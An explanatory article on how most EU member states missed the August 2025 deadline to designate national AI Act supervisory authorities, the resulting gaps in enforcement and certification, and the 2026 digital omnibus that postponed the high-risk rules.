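# The missed August 2025 deadline for naming national AI Act authorities

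## What the AI Act required of member states by 2 August 2025

The 27 member states of the European Union had until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that supervise artificial intelligence under the AI Act. Most missed the deadline. In June 2026 six of them still had not named any authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act's implementation.

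The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which are those in uses or products the Act lists as risky, such as recruitment software or AI in medical devices. For chatbots, deepfakes and some other systems, it requires only that people be able to learn that they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content.

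The European Commission and national governments share enforcement of the AI Act. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which are large models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 that can do many kinds of task and that other companies build into their products. National bodies supervise AI systems, the applications that people and firms use. Marcelin (2026) calls this a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, and cites researchers who consider the national part dominant. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved some AI systems to the AI Office, but supervision of most still depends on a body that each government had to create or choose.

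### The authorities each state had to name

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to designate at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. Both are national competent authorities under the Act.

A notifying authority assesses, approves and monitors the organisations that test AI systems before they reach the market. The Act calls these organisations conformity assessment bodies. One becomes a notified body when the authority has approved it and notified it to the Commission and the other member states. A market surveillance authority deals with systems already on sale or in use. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it receives complaints, investigates, orders corrections and imposes penalties.

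Each member state must also designate one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other member states. The study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* points out that the Act barely defines this role. A single contact helps in a country with a dozen regulators, where citizens and foreign authorities could not easily guess which one to write to.

These authorities are separate from the bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article 77, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Those bodies already existed, so states only had to identify them and publish a list by 2 November 2024. The Future of Life Institute found that all 27 states had done so by June 2026. Belgium had listed 20 bodies and Austria 19, though neither country then had a market surveillance authority or a notifying authority. The Article 77 bodies can demand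 documentation that companies keep under the Act. They can also ask a market surveillance authority to have a high-risk system tested, but this power is of little use where no such authority exists.

### What was due on the day

Five weeks before the deadline Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy, wrote to the governments' representatives in Brussels. The letter, the European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, listed what each state had to send by 2 August 2025:

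- the names and tasks of its national competent authorities, and which of them was the single point of contact (Article 70(2));
- a report on the money and staff of those authorities, with an assessment of whether they were adequate (Article 70(6)), which states must repeat every two years;
- its rules on penalties and other enforcement measures (Article 99(2)).

An annex requested the legal act behind each designation, because an announcement or draft law does not give an authority powers. It also had questions for governments that would not adopt such an act in time: which steps remained, when they expected adoption, and what political factors might delay it.

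Read literally, Article 70(2) of the AI Act sets 2 August 2025 as the deadline only for publishing the authorities' contact details. *The AI Act* (Zenner, 2024), a catalogue of 88 national responsibilities under the law, therefore lists the designation itself as having no concrete time frame. The distinction makes little practical difference, because the chapter containing Article 70 began to apply on 2 August 2025 and a state cannot publish contact details for an authority it has not named.

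The deadline for penalty rules is more open to argument. Article 99(2) requires states to notify the Commission of their rules "at the latest by the date of entry into application", which could mean the date for the penalties chapter (August 2025) or for the Act as a whole (August 2026). The Commission took the earlier date. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025), read the chapter as requiring national penalty rules only by August 2026.

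On either reading, member states had to legislate as well as name an authority, because the Act sets only the upper limits of fines. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* gives these limits as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3 per cent for most other infringements, in each case whichever is higher. National law has to settle the rest, including whether the authority or a court imposes the fine.

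### One regulator or many

Article 70 also requires any body a state chooses to act independently, impartially and without bias. The body needs adequate funds and infrastructure, and enough permanent staff who between them understand AI technologies, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards. Article 28 adds stricter rules for notifying authorities. They may not sell consultancy or do the testing bodies' work themselves, and the official who decides to approve a testing body must not be the one who assessed it.

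Within those limits, governments could assign the roles as they liked. Cyprus made its Commissioner of Communications the notifying authority, the market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. Finland divided the work among existing regulators, including the Energy Authority, the Medicines Agency and the Transport and Communications Agency, which is also the single point of contact. Finland has four notifying authorities.

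The Act's default rules are closer to the Finnish arrangement. Under *Article 74*, the authority that supervises a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, also supervises the high-risk AI inside it, and financial supervisors oversee the high-risk AI that banks and insurers use in their services. A state may depart from either rule if it ensures coordination. For AI in law enforcement, migration control and the courts, the state must choose its data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. The law firm CMS defends the dispersal in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, arguing that nobody can now regulate banking without regulating the AI that banks use, and that the same is true in other sectors.

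CMS's conclusion, based on its count of 2,000, that every member state had complied with Article 70 is hard to accept. The count includes regulators that states had named under older product laws, including the Greek recycling agency, and Marcelin noted that the Commission's list of single points of contact had only eight entries in March 2026. The default rules do narrow the gap, however. A country that named nobody already had a medical device regulator and a banking supervisor, even if it had yet to give them powers under the AI Act. It was much more likely to have no regulator for recruitment software, for chatbots and deepfakes, or for most of the prohibited practices.

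### What stops when an authority is missing

An organisation that wants to test and certify high-risk AI must apply to the notifying authority of the state where it is established. The authority checks the organisation's competence and independence, then notifies the Commission and the other member states. The organisation may assess AI systems under the Act and issue certificates only after this notification, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains. If a state has no notifying authority, organisations established there have nowhere to apply, so they cannot become notified bodies or issue certificates.

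This matters only where the Act requires an outside assessment, as it does for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside testing under their own safety laws, but not for recruitment software. A manufacturer may also use a notified body in another member state, so a missing authority does not by itself shut a country's companies out of the market. But it makes that country's testing bodies unavailable, and if many countries are late at once, manufacturers everywhere have to wait for the few that remain. The EU's legislators later acknowledged the problem in a recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. The recital attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to late national frameworks and late technical standards.

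The market surveillance authority itself acts as the notified body for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities intend to use. The lack of a market surveillance authority therefore also blocks certification of these systems.

Its more obvious effect is on enforcement. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, under the right that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* reproduces. The authority must take the complaint into account, though the article does not promise the complainant a decision. It can then demand documents and, for a high-risk system, the data used to train and test it. It can obtain source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system conforms and other checks have failed. If it finds an infringement, it can order a correction and impose a fine. None of these steps can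 take place without an authority.

Suppose that in September 2026 a small advertising agency uses an AI tool to make a deepfake of a well-known doctor recommending a food supplement, and posts the video without a label. Article 50 of the Act obliges the "deployer" of such a tool to disclose that the content is artificial. The definition of a deployer in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes personal, non-professional use, so the duty would cover the agency's advertisement but not a teenager's prank.

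In a state with a working authority, a viewer who spots the fake complains. The authority asks the agency how it made the video, establishes that the video was AI-generated and unlabelled, and orders the agency to label it or take it down. It may also fine the agency. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two limits, so an agency with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most 3 per cent of turnover, or €60,000.

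In a state without an authority, the agency has broken the same rule, but nobody can fine it for the missing label, and the viewer has no national authority to complain to. The AI Office can't fill this gap. It takes complaints about AI systems built into the largest online platforms and about systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, but PPC Land notes in *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* that it oversees only the providers of those systems, while an advertiser who uses them stays under its national regulator. The viewer can still report the video to the platform. The doctor can go to the data protection authority or sue, because other European and national laws already offer remedies to people harmed by AI, as *Recital 170* notes.

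A government's failure to name an authority does not suspend the agency's obligations or excuse a breach, because the AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds companies directly without a national law to implement it. A court can take the breach into account in a civil case, and an authority that the state names later can still act against a video that remains online.

### When the powers began

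How much harm the delay did in its first year depends on when the authorities' powers began. The original timetable in Article 113 set different start dates for the duty to set up authorities and the powers they would use. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* contains that timetable.

| Date | What began to apply under the original Act |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Chapter I (general provisions) and Chapter II (prohibited practices) |
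| 2 August 2025 | Chapter VII (governance, including Article 70); the part of Chapter III on approving and monitoring testing bodies (Section 4, including Article 28); Chapter XII (penalties), except Article 101 on fines for model providers; Chapter V (duties for general-purpose models); Article 78 (confidentiality) |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything else, including most high-risk requirements, the transparency rules of Article 50, and Chapter IX (market surveillance and complaints, including Articles 74 and 85) |
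| 2 August 2027 | Article 6(1) and the related obligations, for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk dates and left the August 2025 group as it was.

Chapter IX is not among the provisions that apply early, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. Simmons & Simmons pointed this out in March 2025, when Commission guidelines said that the rules on governance, enforcement and penalties would all apply from August 2025. The firm concluded that authorities could not investigate companies under the Act, let alone punish them, until August 2026. The Act's text supports that reading, and the Commission has since adopted it. Its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of national enforcement.

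Between August 2025 and August 2026, the Act gave residents of Denmark no better right to complain than residents of Belgium, even though Denmark's law naming its authorities took effect on the day of the deadline and Belgium had named nobody. The bans on certain practices had applied since February 2025, but the Act had given no national authority the power to enforce them. This gap resulted from the Act's timetable, not from governments missing the deadline. *Recital 179* shows that the legislators knew about it. They expected the prohibitions to have their "full effect" only once enforcement was in place, and in the meantime to count in other proceedings, such as civil cases.

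The late states lost preparation time in that year. According to the same recital, the early date was meant to have the supervisory system running before August 2026. An authority designated on time had twelve months to hire specialists, write complaint procedures and give companies the advice that Article 70 already allowed. The delay harmed certification sooner, because the rules on notified bodies applied from August 2025 and testing organisations in punctual states could start their applications then.

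National powers over prohibited practices and transparency took effect on 2 August 2026. From that day, the viewer of the doctor's video had a right to complain, but a state that had still not named a market surveillance authority had no one to receive the complaint.

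## How most governments came to miss the date

Roberto Viola signed the European Commission's letter to national governments on 25 June 2025. His department emailed it the next morning to the Brussels representations of all 27 member states, with the subject line "Courtesy reminder about upcoming obligations under the AI Act". In the letter, he acknowledged each country's preparations, offered help with drafting national laws and did not mention legal action.

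The annex was more demanding. A government that wanted to assign oversight of AI in regulated products or banks to a body other than the usual supervisor had to justify the choice and explain how the bodies would coordinate. It also had to cite the national law that gave its market surveillance authorities their powers, and describe how its notifying authorities would avoid conflicts of interest with the testing organisations they approve.

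The Commission was also willing to accept draft penalty rules, and its questions for governments without a finished law show that it expected some to be late. In early May, Kroet (2025) had already reported for Euronews that the choice of authority was still unclear in at least half of the member states. A country-by-country table in Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025), dated 13 May, lists 17 of the 27 as "Not yet announced".

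### The position in late July

Shadée Pinto's study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* is the most complete account of where member states stood on 23 July 2025, shortly before the deadline. Between February and July, Pinto searched government and parliament websites, press articles and legal blogs for draft laws and announcements in every member state.

| Stage of the national law | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
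| Adopted | 2 | Denmark, Lithuania |
| Before parliament | 4 | Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, Romania |
| In drafting, or drafted but not yet before parliament | 13 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain |
| No public information | 8 | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Greece, Malta, Netherlands, Portugal, Sweden |

21 governments had not sent a bill to parliament, and 13 had not even announced which authorities they would choose. Pinto relied on public documents, many of them machine-translated, and could not see what ministries had settled in private. This matters for Cyprus, where Pinto found no law even though the government had announced its authorities and was among the first to notify the Commission. The table makes Romania look further along than it was, because the bill before its parliament did not deal with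 the AI Act's authorities.

Pinto could also compare the planned arrangements of 14 states. Two of these plans are weaker evidence, because Bulgaria's came from a small party and Germany's predated a change of government. Nine of the 14 states planned a single notifying authority, and none planned more than four. Most planned to divide market surveillance among many more authorities. Half of the states planned three or fewer, and the other half planned between five and thirteen. The real numbers were probably higher, because Pinto left out existing product regulators that the national texts did not name.

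### The deadline passes

HmbBfDI's *Frist zur Benennung von KI-Aufsicht abgelaufen* (2025), a press release from the data protection office of the German city-state of Hamburg, announced on 31 July that the federal government had missed the 2 August deadline. Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, complained that companies and public bodies now had no binding contact for questions about the AI Act, and that this also hurt Germany as a place to develop AI. It was still unclear, for example, who would supervise AI in schools. The Hamburg office was already training staff to examine AI systems, partly because so many people were asking it for advice.

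Data protection authorities hoped for a share of the work, so Fuchs was not neutral, but the complaint about the missing contact was accurate. According to Kroet's *German government urged to start proper supervision of AI* (2025), the German consumer federation VZBV feared that without supervision companies could manipulate consumers, for instance by analysing callers' voices in real time. Even if Germany had met the deadline, it could not have used the Act to stop this in August 2025, because national enforcement powers began a year later.

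Kroet's report, published on 6 August, also contains the Commission's first reaction. An unnamed official told Euronews that some states had sent notifications, which the Commission was considering. The report adds that most states seemed to have missed the deadline, but it is unclear whether this was the official's judgement or Kroet's. The AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, moved its meeting from 18 September to 24 October. ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) cites a Portuguese government source who said the meeting was moved because most member states were behind schedule.

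On 3 September, the Commission's published list of states that had notified it of a single point of contact had seven entries: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The list is a poor guide to which states had met the deadline. It omitted Denmark, whose law had been in force for a month, but included Luxembourg, whose parliament had not yet passed the bill that would give the authorities their powers. A government could notify the Commission of a body before that body had legal authority to act, and the Commission was still checking the notifications it had received.

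Pinto counts only Denmark and Lithuania as having legally designated their authorities on time. Cyprus may be a third, depending on the legal basis for its early notification. Five more states adopted a legal act in the second half of 2025. The details in the table come mainly from the Future of Life Institute.

| State | Legal act | Date | Market surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Statutory Instrument No 366 of 2025 | 2025 | 15 existing bodies, with the enterprise minister as single point of contact |
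| Italy | Law No 132/2025 | Dated 23 September, in force 10 October 2025 | National Cybersecurity Agency |
| Hungary | Government Decree 344/2025 | 2025 | Minister for Enterprise Development |
| Slovenia | National implementing law | In force November 2025 | Agency for Communication Networks and Services, with other bodies |
| Finland | Law 1377/2025 | In force 1 January 2026 | Existing regulators, coordinated by the Transport and Communications Agency |

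Finland had passed legislation by December, but its authorities gained their powers only on 1 January 2026. According to the institute's figures, at least 18 of the 27 member states had not designated both kinds of authority by then.

### Why governments were late

Most explanations come from outside observers. Governments published plans and timetables but rarely gave reasons for missing the date. Pinto infers three general causes from the public record: disputes over who should get which powers, slow legislation, and national politics.

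The best documented reason is the time it takes to pass a law. Governments had a year from the Act's entry into force to pass the laws they needed. Finland started promptly, with a first draft in October 2024, but its law took effect more than fourteen months later. According to Clyde & Co, the government had expected to present the final version in May 2025. Luxembourg's government introduced its bill in December 2024, and parliament was still examining it on the day of the deadline. Poland had planned to adopt its proposal in the second quarter of 2025, but in late July the bill had not reached parliament.

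Ireland and Hungary avoided much of this by using a statutory instrument and a government decree, which ministers can issue without a new act of parliament. Pinto still listed Ireland as drafting on 23 July, and six weeks later it was on the Commission's list. Not every government could take this route, since constitutions differ on whether ministers alone may create powers to investigate and fine. Spain had set up a dedicated AI supervisor in 2023, but Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the country as behind on the August deadline.

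Germany is the clearest case of an election causing delay. In December 2024 the outgoing government had prepared a draft that gave the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms, energy and other networks. An early election followed in February 2025 (Pinto's study says March), and Pinto argues that governments tend to limit themselves to routine business in such periods. In May, Clyde & Co could not tell whether the new coalition would build on the old draft. The coalition agreement promised only that implementation would favour innovation and avoid red tape and fragmented supervision. The new digital ministry's draft again named the Bundesnetzagentur. The election seems to have delayed Germany by several months without changing the choice of regulator.

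A change of government does not explain every state's failure to decide. Belgium's 2025–2029 coalition agreement pointed to the postal and telecoms regulator as the main supervisor, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the government did not designate it.

Rivalry between regulators slowed France. Pinto cites the French news service Contexte, which reported months of difficulty in dividing the work, including disagreements over AI in democratic processes and critical infrastructure. The data protection authority, the CNIL, had publicly asked for a role. The plan France announced after the deadline included 17 market surveillance authorities and made the CNIL responsible for 15 areas of AI use. The negotiations were closed and this account comes from an observer, but the plan looks like the result of hard bargaining.

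Germany had a similar dispute. In *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025), dated 4 September, the data protection authorities of the German states sharply criticised the ministry's draft for giving the Bundesnetzagentur oversight of AI that affects fundamental rights. They argued that the AI Act had already assigned this work to them, which overstates their case because the Act also allows an equally independent body to do it. The statement came a month after the deadline, so it doesn't prove that the dispute caused the delay, though Clyde & Co had already noted in May that the data protection authorities wanted part of the role.

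Governments differed on whether to involve their data protection authorities in enforcing the Act. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, had recommended in July 2024 that its members supervise high-risk AI. Of the 14 states whose plans Pinto compared, nine gave their data protection authority a market surveillance role and five gave it no role at all.

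The legal form a government chose seems to have mattered more than the number of regulators it had to coordinate. The number is still a plausible cause of delay, but the evidence is mixed. A Latvian government report proposed 12 to 14 market surveillance authorities, and Latvia had not passed the necessary law by the end of 2025. But Ireland designated 15 bodies and finished earlier than most, while Poland wanted a single new commission and was late. Germany's difficulty was constitutional as well as practical. Commenting on the federal bill, the city-state of Hamburg accepted that uniform application would be preferable, but argued that each state must choose the authority that supervises its own schools, police and other public bodies. With 16 states, that could mean many more authorities.

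A lack of money is the explanation with the least evidence. Fuchs's office cited the Act's staffing requirements as a reason to hurry. Those requirements could equally have made finance ministries hesitate, but that is an inference, and none of the governments discussed here publicly blamed its budget. Portugal comes closest to a documented case, but its funding problem concerned a different law.

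### Portugal's route to a regulator

Portugal met its first AI Act deadline, 2 November 2024, by naming 14 bodies to oversee fundamental rights under Article 77. The government's *List of entities overseeing the protection of fundamental rights* includes the telecoms regulator Anacom, the media and health regulators, the criminal police and several ministry inspectorates. These bodies are separate from the market surveillance and notifying authorities that the Act also requires, which Portugal still did not have.

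On 31 July 2025, two days before the deadline, Portugal's cabinet approved a bill that would make Anacom the sole authority under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This was separate from the AI Act designation. ECO News' *Government misses deadline to appoint artificial intelligence regulator* (2025) reported that the decision surprised some of those involved. The data protection and media regulators already had roles under the Digital Services Act, and a proposal to increase their funding had failed. Parliament later restored a role for both. According to Costa e Silva's *Portugal establishes ANACOM as the national digital service coordinator* (2026), the law of April 2026 made Anacom the coordinator and also gave the other two regulators responsibilities.

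The cabinet's decision strengthened speculation that Anacom would also supervise AI, but the government did not confirm it. As of late August, the Ministry of State Reform, which is responsible for AI policy, had not answered ECO News's questions about whether it had chosen an authority, and the Commission would not say whether Portugal had notified it.

Portugal named its AI supervisor on 19 September, seven weeks late. Andersen's *AI Act* (2025), a note by a law firm in Lisbon, records that the government chose Anacom to supervise AI in cooperation with the central bank and the insurance and securities regulators. Andersen told clients to expect audits, formal requests for information and possible penalties now that a supervisor existed, but this advice was almost a year premature.

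Sources disagree on whether Portugal had legally designated an authority. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Portugal* calls the September decision a formal designation. The Future of Life Institute treats it as an announcement by the secretary of state for digitalisation and lists Portugal among the states with only partial clarity. The institute's reading is safer because neither CMS nor Andersen cites a legal act giving Anacom its new powers, and CMS adds that Portugal has no plans for specific AI legislation.

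In a commentary from the business school Católica-Lisbon, the author supported giving Anacom the job but noted that Anacom would have to retrain some staff and hire others. The author also asked whether Anacom would be as independent of the government in supervising AI as it had to be in regulating telecoms. The government had also not chosen a notifying authority by the end of 2025.

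## The argument over delay and the digital omnibus, July 2025 to July 2026

While many governments were still choosing their regulators, several joined companies in asking the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act. In Brussels this is called "stopping the clock", which means moving the dates on which a law's obligations begin without changing the obligations. The EU had already done this for some of its corporate sustainability rules. Poland, which chaired the Council of the EU (where national ministers adopt laws) in the first half of 2025, collected ideas for simplifying digital rules. Its 2 June note, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the EU, 2025), includes a suggestion to postpone laws such as the AI Act if compliance tools like standards were not available.

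The missing tools were mainly harmonised standards. These are European technical standards that turn a legal requirement, such as human oversight, into steps a company can follow and document. If a company follows them, the law presumes that it complies.

### Who wanted a pause, and why

Ministers discussed a pause in early June. Jan Kavalirek, Czechia's deputy industry minister, wanted two more years for every part of the Act that did not yet apply. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, supported simpler rules but said the task was to synchronise clocks, not stop them. Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, who would not rule out postponing some parts if standards and guidelines were late.

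Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, also cited the missing standards, telling parliament that it was confusing for the Act to take effect without common ones, according to Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* In July he wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to ask for a grace period, as MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025) reports. The technology trade association CCIA Europe wanted implementation suspended until the standards were available, according to Stieffatre's *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*.

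The most prominent request came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of European companies led by the investment firm General Catalyst. More than 50 business leaders signed its open letter, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral. They wanted a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and complained of unclear and overlapping rules, unfinished standards and guidelines, and a code of practice for general-purpose models that the Commission had not yet published.

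None of these requests, as published or reported, gave missing national authorities as a reason. Andrews mentioned that some countries had no lead regulator, but only as background. The deadline for naming one was still weeks away, and a government that used the lack of one as an argument would have drawn attention to its own unfinished work.

### The Commission's refusal

On 4 July 2025 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) reported this as a rebuff to companies and several governments.

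The full exchange, in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), is less final than the headline. Regnier argued that Parliament and the Council had set the dates in law and the Commission had to enforce them. That is correct, but the Commission can also propose changing a law, and in the same answer Regnier mentioned a simplification package due later that year. A reporter then recalled an interview in which Virkkunen had promised a decision on the pause the following month, depending on progress with the standards, and Regnier did not dispute this.

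The Commission held the same position in September. Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a parliamentary committee that an "overall moratorium" was not under consideration, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). The word "overall" left room for postponing part of the Act, which the Commission proposed two months later.

Five days after the July refusal of a pause, 43 organisations and nine individuals, mostly academics, signed the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The signatories objected that industry was using late standards to justify a delay when industry itself was mainly responsible for the lateness. They also wanted a full impact assessment before any change to the law.

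### Two readings of the missed deadline

After 2 August, both sides could use the missing authorities as evidence. In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025) of 23 September, 31 organisations complained that almost no member state had met its obligations. They wanted governments to pass their laws by the end of the year and give the authorities enough resources. They also urged the Commission to use its oversight powers against late states and not to change the Act or its dates.

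DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, drew the opposite conclusion in *AI omnibus*, dated 16 February 2026. It argued that companies could not realistically comply while standards were missing, guidance was pending and national authorities were not fully set up. The Commission had already proposed a delay, and the association wanted lawmakers to adopt it quickly as a separate law.

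DIGITALEUROPE's argument is much stronger for standards than for authorities. Under the high-risk rules, a company that makes recruitment software has to manage risks, check its data, keep technical documentation and provide for human oversight, and then carry out its own assessment of the product. None of this requires a regulator's approval, but the company needs to know what counts as adequate, and it would learn that mainly from standards and Commission guidelines. Standards are voluntary, so it could demonstrate compliance in another way, but at greater cost and with less certainty.

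The main effect of the missing regulator is that nobody checks whether this company complies. The company also has no national authority to ask for advice, and no national sandbox, a scheme in which companies test new systems under supervision before selling them. It cannot find out how strictly its future supervisor will read the rules. These are disadvantages, especially for a small firm, but they do not prevent compliance.

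Certification is different because, as the trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies, TIC Council, pointed out, its members cannot become notified bodies under the Act without the national structures to approve them. This is the best argument for treating late designation as a compliance problem, since even a well-prepared manufacturer may have to wait for a certificate. It applies only to systems that need an outside assessment. Naming the authorities would not completely solve the shortage of certifiers, since DIGITALEUROPE reported that those already approved under product safety laws were not always equipped, or willing, to seek a second approval for AI.

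EDRi's position is also incomplete, because companies would still have had no standards even if governments had named every authority in September 2025. The July letter blamed industry for the lack of standards, while DIGITALEUROPE blamed the novelty of the subject and said work could not start in earnest until the Act was adopted. Even if EDRi was right, a small software company that had no part in drafting the standards would still have had none to follow.

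The two delays were also connected, because inspectors, like companies, need to know what an adequate risk management system looks like. According to DIGITALEUROPE, several authorities had indicated that they were unlikely to reach full enforcement capacity before 2027, particularly because standards and guidance were repeatedly delayed.

### Whether delay rewards the late states

After a round table in September 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, warned that the stop-the-clock debate was a "vicious circle" that could lead governments to put off appointing their authorities. Stieffatre reported the warning in October in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

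The possibility of a pause cannot explain most of the original lateness, because most states had still announced no authority in mid-May 2025, before ministers debated the pause in June. Five more states adopted legal acts in the second half of the year despite the debate. The possible pause may have mattered more for the states that were still undecided in 2026, since a minister has less reason to hurry a difficult bill through parliament if the rules it would enforce may not apply for another year. However, no government has given this as a reason.

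Some states that had met the deadline also supported a pause. Stieffatre lists Denmark and Lithuania among the supporters, along with three late states, Czechia, Finland and Portugal. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, argued that companies could not comply without guidelines and standards, and that it was "our fault if we're not ready".

### The proposal of November 2025

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act as part of a wider "omnibus", a package that changes several digital laws at once. The proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (COM(2025) 836), made late designation part of the official case for delay. Its explanatory memorandum lists delays in designating authorities and conformity assessment bodies first among the problems revealed in consultations, ahead of missing standards, guidance and compliance tools. The Commission warned that these delays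 could raise costs for companies and public bodies and slow innovation.

The Commission did not show how much of the problem came from the authorities. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million for the whole proposal, including many changes unrelated to timing. It also did no impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical and offered no policy options worth comparing. EDRi's signatories had asked for an assessment in July.

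The Commission wanted a movable start date for the high-risk rules. Once it adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, the rules would apply six months later to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and twelve months later to AI in regulated products. For example, if the Commission had adopted the decision on 1 December 2026, the rules for recruitment software would have started on 1 June 2027. If the decision came too late or not at all, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

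This trigger did not depend on national authorities. The proposal gives harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt if standards are lacking) and Commission guidelines as examples of measures that would count. The list is not exhaustive, but a functioning regulator is hard to describe as a measure in support of compliance. The Commission could therefore have started the countdown while several countries had no authority, and the countdown would not have started any sooner if all 27 had named theirs.

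The Commission cited two kinds of delay to justify moving the date, but made the new date depend on only one of them.

### From movable to fixed dates

The movable date had critics on both sides of the wider argument. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor criticised it in their joint opinion of 20 January 2026. DIGITALEUROPE supported linking the rules to standards in principle, but disliked leaving key dates to the Commission's judgement. It argued that companies typically need at least twelve months to build a published standard into their products, twice the period the Commission had proposed for listed uses.

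Parliament and the Council replaced the mechanism with fixed dates. They used the Commission's two fallback dates, which set the longest delay it had proposed. This gave companies certainty, but the rules can no longer take effect sooner if standards are ready early.

Lawmakers did not follow DIGITALEUROPE's advice to separate the delay from the other amendments. The association had warned that the deadline of 2 August 2026 would force them to rush, since an ordinary EU law had taken about 20 months on average in the previous parliamentary term. The omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to signature. Negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved the law on 29 June. The EU published it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

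| Obligation | Original date | Commission proposal | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States name their authorities (Article 70) | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | Movable, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Movable, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
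| Each state has a working AI sandbox | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2027 |
| Generative AI systems already on the market mark their output | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

The delay also allows more systems to stay exempt after the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt from most of them until its maker significantly changes the design, and the exemption covers further units of the same model. Recruitment software first sold in the EU in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

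### What the law changed for national authorities

The digital omnibus left the deadline in Article 70 unchanged. Its only amendment to that article concerns the advice that authorities may give to companies, so a state without an authority in July 2026 was still almost a year late. The law did help late states in practice, by giving them more time before their authorities had to deal with the high-risk rules and an extra year to set up a sandbox.

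It also reduced the national workload by making the AI Office solely responsible for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and for most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. National authorities remain responsible for several sensitive areas even when one company makes both the model and the system. These include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions.

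The Commission had presented this transfer partly as help for member states that struggled to find specialised staff. It estimated that the new tasks, including an EU-level sandbox, would need 53 full-time equivalent staff, 15 of them redeployed from elsewhere in the Commission. Governments accepted the transfer but wanted limits on it. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes a Council draft that gave the Commission less flexibility. The final law sets out the AI Office's main enforcement powers, which the Commission had proposed to define later in its own act, and includes rules on inspections, fines and the rights of companies under investigation.

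National authorities are still needed after the transfer. An authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months. The request has to go through the country's single point of contact, so a country without one cannot make such a request.

A change to Article 77 makes a missing authority more damaging. Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can no longer use the Act to demand documentation directly from a company. They now have to request it from the market surveillance authority, which obtains it from the company if necessary. In a state without a market surveillance authority, such as Belgium in June 2026, there is no one to receive the request, though these bodies keep any powers they have under other laws.

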